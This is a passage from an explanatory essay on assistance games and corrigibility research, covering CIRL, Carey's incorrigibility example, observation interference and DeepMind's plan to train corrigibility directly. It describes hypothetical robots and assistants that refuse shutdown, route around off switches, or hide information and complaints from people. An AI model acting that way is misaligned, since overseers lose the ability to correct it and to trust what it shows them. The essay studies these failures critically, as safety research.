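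Another approach is to help people without inferring their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, roughly their ability to influence what happens. For example, fetching a ladder may help whether someone wants to paint a wall or change a bulb. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a related project for language models, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which Dragan co-wrote. But people don't always want more options, and someone trying to give up gambling may want an assistant to take some away.

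### When the AI has the wrong model of people

In the Minecraft experiment, the quality of the assistant depended on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated people who maximised their reward, with or without some randomness. These completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. A model that combined planning with imitation of real players reached 26 per cent and generally produced better assistants.

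That model came from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and the researchers knew which house each person was trying to build. This gave them the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be obtained from behaviour alone. Nobody has equivalent information about what a user wants from a career or a marriage.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies robots that help people who are still finding out which options they like. People got better results when the robot had an accurate model of how they learned. If it instead modeled them as already knowing what they liked and making only random errors, its help could leave them worse off than no help.

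Mistakes in the robot's model of what people might want are more dangerous, because they can also defeat the off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a single typing error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

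The faulty robot is just as uncertain about θ as the others, but it prefers the risky action whichever value is correct. No instruction can change this preference, including an instruction to shut down. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can gain at most 2 in the other cases, they would be better off without the robot.

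If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can get 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where someone could stop it, it will take that route, and the person can again expect a loss. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove the module, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the assistance framework.

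One reply is that programmers could give the robot a range of possible goals and worlds wide enough to always include the true ones. Carey answers that reasoning about every possible goal and world is intractable, so programmers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces uncertainty about the goal with five objectives in strict order of priority: obeying people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. An AI system built this way would accept a shutdown even if it were sure that its task was worthwhile. The paper's proof assumes that developers can measure each objective accurately, including truthfulness, which human raters often can't judge.

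### When the AI has learned enough

The off-switch table illustrates another objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that starts at 80 per cent confidence will wait for the fallible person. After watching that person for a year, it may reach 99 per cent and stop waiting. The robot accepts correction only while it expects to learn something from it.

Defenders reply that a good assistant should behave this way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *is cirl a promising agenda* writes, "I just want an AI that does good things and not bad things." If the robot really knows what people want, stopping it usually makes them worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, so even a robot that knows θ exactly can have a reason to listen.

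The reply works for a robot whose confidence is justified. But Carey's faulty robot is just as confident that the person is mistaken, so it would refuse to be switched off in the same way, and it is the robot people mainly need an off switch for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide whether to act.

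### Hiding things to help

Assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to hide failures, but an assistant can have other reasons to control what people see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Russell, identify three in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024).

An assistant may hide some information to convey what it knows. Suppose it has found that some software packages are unsafe but has no way to tell the user. It can remove them from the user's list of options, which leads to a better choice but also keeps the user from seeing other information about them.

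An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone wants. If a shopper always picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant could hide the prices to see which features the shopper prefers. This incentive disappears if the shopper acts optimally or can state a preference.

The remaining incentive comes from human error. If someone tends to fall for misleading adverts, an assistant that hides the adverts may improve their decisions. This is harmless only if the assistant is right about what counts as an error. An assistant with a wrong model of people could hide their complaints, as the city planner in DeepMind's Scenario 4 does, while trying to maximise what it takes to be their reward.

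Someone reading a log with missing lines can't tell whether the system removed them to look good, to help, or by mistake. Assistance therefore still needs a way for people to find out what the AI system knows, as informed oversight requires.

### DeepMind would train the behaviour directly

DeepMind's plan discusses this work under corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when developers or users try to correct it or, more generally, if it keeps them informed and in control. Shah and colleagues write that researchers have suggested getting "some of the benefits of corrigibility" from agents that are uncertain about their goal and learn it from human behaviour. They cite *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Shah's 2020 paper for this suggestion.

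They don't expect corrigibility to appear by default, because a system pursuing a goal may resist changes that would make the goal harder to achieve. But they hope there is a clear difference between a system that is truly corrigible and one that only appears to be. If so, a system trained to be corrigible in familiar situations might stay corrigible in new ones. They think developers could train a system to be corrigible "entirely through the choice of datasets and rewards", without a new algorithm. For example, they could train it to volunteer any information it expects the user would want.

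The plan recommends that agents clarify what users want before starting a task, citing Shah's 2020 paper and a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues, as well as explain themselves and check before important steps. An ideal assistant asks a question because the answer helps it serve the user, but Shah and colleagues value these exchanges mainly because they help users monitor the agent, which is useful even if the agent doesn't care about the answer. They include corrigibility and user interaction among design choices that support the main safety measures but are not enough on their own.

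The plan also discusses training agents to act as if they did not know some aspect of the world, by preparing for whichever case would leave them with the most regret. This could make them less overconfident in new situations, but such general caution does not make an agent look to people for evidence about its goal.

DeepMind's approach fits the way developers now build AI systems. In AssistanceZero, the programmers gave the neural network a separate output for its guesses about the blueprint. A large language model has no separate output for guesses about what its user wants. Developers train it by rewarding certain behaviour, without specifying the internal process that produces that behaviour. A model that asks good questions may be uncertain about the user's goal, or it may have learned that questions earn rewards.

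The two approaches also fail in different ways. An ideal assistant defers because deferring serves the person, so it may stop once it becomes confident. A model trained to accept correction could go on accepting it even at 100 per cent confidence. But no theorem shows that it will, and the habit may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. Carey's example suggests that having a theorem is less of an advantage than it looks, since one wrong sign is enough to break the theorem's assumptions.

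Developers could still get closer to assistance games by choosing the right rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF usually compares single replies, which discourages the assistant from asking questions, because a question doesn't immediately give the user an answer. Suppose a coding assistant's best guess at an ambiguous request is right 60 per cent of the time, and asking one question would raise that to 95 per cent. A rater who sees only the next reply may well prefer the guess. To reward the question reliably, the developer would have to score the whole conversation by whether the user ended up with the right program, and would need some way to know which program that was.

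Shah made a related distinction on TalkRL between how developers train a system and what the system then does. He said human feedback could train a system that behaves like an assistant. He was already at DeepMind and said he would keep arguing there for AI systems that combine learning what people want with acting on it, though he didn't plan to do more work on the mathematics.
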